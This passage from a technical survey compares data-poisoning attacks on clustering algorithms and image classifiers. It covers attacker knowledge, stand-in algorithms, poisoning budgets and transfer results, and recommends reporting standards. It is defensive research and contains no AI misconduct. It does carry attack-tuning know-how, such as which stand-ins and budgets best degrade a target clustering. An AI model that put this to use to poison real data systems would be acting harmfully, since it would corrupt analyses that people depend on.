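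For k-means, if both measures lead to the same cluster centres, it is enough that the attack leaves a point closer to the new centre by more than 2ζ under the approximate measure. The point is then closer under the true measure too, because the error can add at most ζ to one distance and subtract at most ζ from the other.

This condition is hard to meet when clusters are large. In the k-means example with about 100 points in each cluster and centres 10 apart, moving one point leaves other points near the boundary at most about 0.04 closer to the second centre than to the first. The guarantee therefore holds only for errors below 0.02, or 0.4% of the distances involved. The attack might still succeed with a larger error, but the theorem doesn't show that this is likely.

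*Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* describes its attacks as successful "even though true metric is unknown", but the search runs the real clustering algorithm on every candidate, so every result it uses depends on the true metric. The attacker needs their own metric only to choose which point to alter. For that they use Euclidean distance, which k-means and Ward's method also use. The paper reports no results with error deliberately added to the attacker's metric, so we don't know how much a wrong metric would weaken the attack.

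### The wrong algorithm

Villani and colleagues provide the most useful numbers on attacks by someone with missing knowledge. They prepared attacks on three stand-ins that imitated HDBSCAN\*, DBSCAN\* (a close relative of DBSCAN) and single-linkage, then ran six real algorithms on the poisoned data. One of the six, average-linkage, merges the clusters with the smallest average distance between their points.

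The table gives the AMI after each attack, first for a low budget and then for a high one. The low budget is s = 0.01 and δ = 0.2 on MNIST, and s = 0.05 and δ = 0.2 on the newsgroup posts. The high budget is s = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 on both. "Direct" means the search tested its candidates on the real target. The direct figures come from the published differences and may be off by 0.01.

| Data and target | Direct | HDBSCAN\* stand-in | DBSCAN\* stand-in | Single-linkage stand-in |
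|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HDBSCAN\* | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.08 | 0.33 / 0.10 |
| MNIST, complete-linkage | 0.98 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.94 |
| MNIST, average-linkage | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.92 |
| MNIST, Ward | 0.98 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.94 |
| Newsgroups, HDBSCAN\* | 0.69 / 0.49 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.96 |
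| Newsgroups, complete-linkage | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| Newsgroups, average-linkage | 0.79 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Newsgroups, Ward | 0.72 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 |

The 2026 journal version captions the MNIST results as newsgroup results, but its own text and the 2024 preprint by Villani and colleagues both identify them as MNIST results.

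If the attacker knows the target is HDBSCAN\*, the attack loses almost no effectiveness by using the matching stand-in. A wrong stand-in weakens the attack somewhat on MNIST and makes it fail on the newsgroup posts, where the AMI stays at 0.96 even with the high budget.

The DBSCAN\* and single-linkage stand-ins may do badly because they are too easy to break. Every attack on real DBSCAN\* and single-linkage, at either budget, brought the AMI to 0.07 or less on MNIST and to about 0.2 on the newsgroup posts. If a stand-in breaks as easily, the search reaches its best score after a few small changes, and the penalty on altered entries discourages any more. Those changes do little to an algorithm that is harder to break. An attacker who doesn't know the target may do better to use a stand-in that is hard to break.

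Scores that don't change with the budget also need a control. Neither version reports how well DBSCAN\* or single-linkage clusters the clean data, although this played some part in choosing the settings in both. If the AMI compares the output before and after the attack, as Villani and colleagues describe, the smallest attack tested was already far more than enough to degrade the clustering. If it compares the output with the true labels, the two algorithms may have performed poorly even before the attack. Adding a column with the score at a budget of zero would settle this.

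Villani and colleagues conclude that complete-linkage, average-linkage and Ward's method are more robust, which holds for these attacks on these datasets. For Ward's method, this conclusion seems at odds with the one-image attacks, which switched 24 of 363 digits. The resistance of Ward's method may be due to the unusually clean MNIST data.

Cinà and colleagues ran another kind of transfer test, which doesn't belong in this comparison. They altered images to mislead k-means++ and then showed them to classifiers trained on 60,000 FashionMNIST images. The classifiers made more mistakes on the altered images. This wasn't poisoning, because their training data was unaltered, and the test measured errors only on the altered images.

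### Putting a price on missing knowledge

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues suggested using the perfect-knowledge attack as a yardstick, by asking how close a less informed attacker can get to the same damage. One can also hold the damage fixed and compare the budgets. The price of missing knowledge is then

M_part(τ) − M_full(τ),

where M_full is the minimum budget for an attacker who knows everything, M_part is the minimum for one who doesn't, and both have to reach the threshold τ on the real target.

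For single-linkage clustering, it is easy to calculate how many extra points an attacker needs when they don't know the exact cut. Suppose the attacker wants to bridge a gap of 10 and the analyst cuts the dendrogram at 2.4. An attacker who knows the cut needs 4 points. One who knows only that the cut lies between 1.5 and 3 needs 6 points to be certain of success, which is 2 more. If all cuts in that range are equally likely, 5 points work 89% of the time, so an attacker who would settle for an 80% chance needs only 1 extra point.

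An attacker who can't test candidates on the real system has to submit one without knowing whether it will work, so M_part should be the smallest budget at which a stated share of runs succeeds on the target. M_full should come from the best run, because an attacker with full knowledge can test candidates before submitting one.

Villani and colleagues tested only two budgets per dataset, too few to measure how much more budget an attacker needs when they don't know the algorithm, but their tables do give rough limits. For HDBSCAN\* on MNIST with a threshold of 0.25, the right stand-in succeeds at the low budget and the wrong ones only at the high budget. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm therefore needs a larger budget, but at most the high one, which allows ten times as many images and 2.5 times as large a change per pixel. With a threshold of 0.4, every stand-in succeeds at the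 low budget, so any extra budget needed is too small to detect. On the newsgroup posts with a threshold of 0.5, the right stand-in succeeds at the high budget, while the wrong ones achieve almost nothing at either. They would need a larger budget than those tested, and it's possible that no budget is large enough.

The measured extra budget that a less informed attacker needs is sometimes negative. At the high budget, the attack prepared on the HDBSCAN\* stand-in lowered complete-linkage on the newsgroup posts to 0.65, while the direct attack reached only 0.74. With a threshold of 0.7, the less informed attacker would seem to need a smaller budget. The true difference can't be negative, because an attacker who knows everything can always copy the other attack. A negative figure means the direct search missed a stronger attack, and M_full should then be based on the best attack found by any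 method.

A comparison should count the genetic attack's queries to the target separately from Sonic's private runs, because weighting them equally would hide the main practical difference between the two attacks.

### Lessons from attacks re-run under common conditions

Poisoning attacks on image classifiers are similarly hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated four attacks that alter training images so that a classifier later mislabels a chosen image or any image with a trigger. In settings close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time, but one used 5 poisoned images and another 800, and they attacked different models.

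Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks, *feature collision* and *convex polytope*, work by making poisoned images resemble the chosen image inside the neural network. Adding random crops and flips to the training, which is standard practice, cut feature collision's success rate from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%. Mirroring the chosen image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. When the victim used a different network from the one the attacker had practised on, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time.

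They also built a benchmark in which every attack has the same limit on pixel changes, and the same number of poisoned images within each test. Some of the results, for a classifier retrained on top of a fixed network, were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, network known | CIFAR-10, network unknown | TinyImageNet, network known | TinyImageNet, network unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
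| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Convex polytope does better than feature collision on one dataset and much worse on the other. The strongest attack in the table is only about a tenth as successful when the attacker doesn't know the network.

Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1%, varied the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend. The curves for feature collision and convex polytope crossed. Attacks on datasets of different sizes therefore aren't comparable just because they poison the same percentage of the data. The same is true of clustering attacks that build bridges between clusters.

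They also found that the convex polytope paper had put a hard cap on how much its own attack could change each pixel, but had compared it with a version of feature collision that only penalized Euclidean distance. The comparison on digits 4 and 1 shows how much such a mismatch can matter.

The choice of classes also made a large difference. The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope mostly used one pair of classes each, such as frogs and airplanes, and success rates changed greatly with random pairs. Clustering experiments have also used selected pairs. Cinà and colleagues attacked ankle boots and shirts, and Villani and colleagues chose pairs that the algorithms separated best. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so an experimenter could draw 20 at random and report the minimum budget for each.

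The number of trials also matters when comparing clustering attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran most tests 100 times, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With the five runs common in clustering papers, the standard error is 22 points.

Other findings concern the training of neural networks and matter only for deep clustering. Ordinary clustering doesn't use random crops or flips. Its nearest equivalent is preprocessing, so researchers should test attacks with the scaling, feature selection and sampling that a working system would use. The success rates don't apply to clustering either, because making a classifier mislabel one image is a different task from degrading a clustering. A benchmark with a fixed number of poisoned images also doesn't measure the smallest number that would work.

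AttackBench, a 2025 benchmark by Cinà, Rony and others, evaluates attacks that use a model's gradients. Most clustering algorithms have no usable gradients, so a ranking of those attacks can't be applied to clustering. Researchers can still follow AttackBench's practice of testing many attacks under one set of rules.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison in clustering is Villani and colleagues' test of Sonic against the slower search. Both had the same data, limits and number of rounds, but Sonic tested candidates on a stand-in for HDBSCAN\*, while the slower search used HDBSCAN\* itself. Any difference in their scores is therefore probably due to the stand-in or to chance. No similar test has yet compared attacks that add points with attacks that alter existing ones.

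### What to report

A reader can compare an attack with others if the paper states:

- how the experimenter chose the data and clusters, and how well each algorithm does on them without an attack
- what the attacker knows about the data, features, algorithm and settings, and what output the attacker can see
- which points and values the attacker may change, including valid ranges and any outlier test
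- the number of points and entries changed, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes, and the sizes of the dataset and clusters
- the score, the reference clustering, the threshold and the treatment of altered and noise points
- queries to the real target, runs on stand-ins and runs used for tuning, each counted separately
- the result of every run, including failures

Releasing the poisoned data and the resulting cluster labels would let others rescore the attack and fill in most of what a paper leaves out.

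### The main attacks side by side

Each row below describes one setting, usually one with a small budget and clear damage. The data differ across rows, so the table doesn't rank the attacks. Only the one-point and genetic attacks share an algorithm and a dataset (the digits 4 and 1 from Digits). A blank cell means the value is missing.

| Attack and target | Attacker knows | Points changed | Largest change to one entry | Effect | Clusterings run per attack | Repeats |
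|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013, single-linkage on MNIST | Everything | About 2 added to 990 | Any value in the valid range | 3 clusters became about 100 | Up to 101 | 5 |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2014, Malheur | Everything | About 31 added to 1,565 | Added behaviour only | 40 clusters became 5 | | 5 |
| Crussell and Kegelmeyer, 2015, DBSCAN on apps | Everything | 8 added per full bridge at T = 0.8 | | One cluster fewer per bridge | 1 | |
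| *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, 2020, Ward on Digits | Data, output, approximate distance | 1 of 363 altered | 11.89 out of 16 | 24 switched, ARI 0.75 | | |
| Cinà and colleagues, 2020, Ward on Digits | Data, output | 1 of 363 altered | 5.94 out of 16 | 24 switched, ARI 0.75 | 150 | 20 |
| Cinà and colleagues, 2020, k-means++ on FashionMNIST | Data, output | 8 to 480 of 1,600 altered | 0.05 to 1 | | 110 | 5 |
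| Villani and colleagues, 2024, HDBSCAN\* on MNIST | Data, algorithm | 20 or 40 of 4,000 altered | 0.2 | AMI 0.15 | 110, on a stand-in | |
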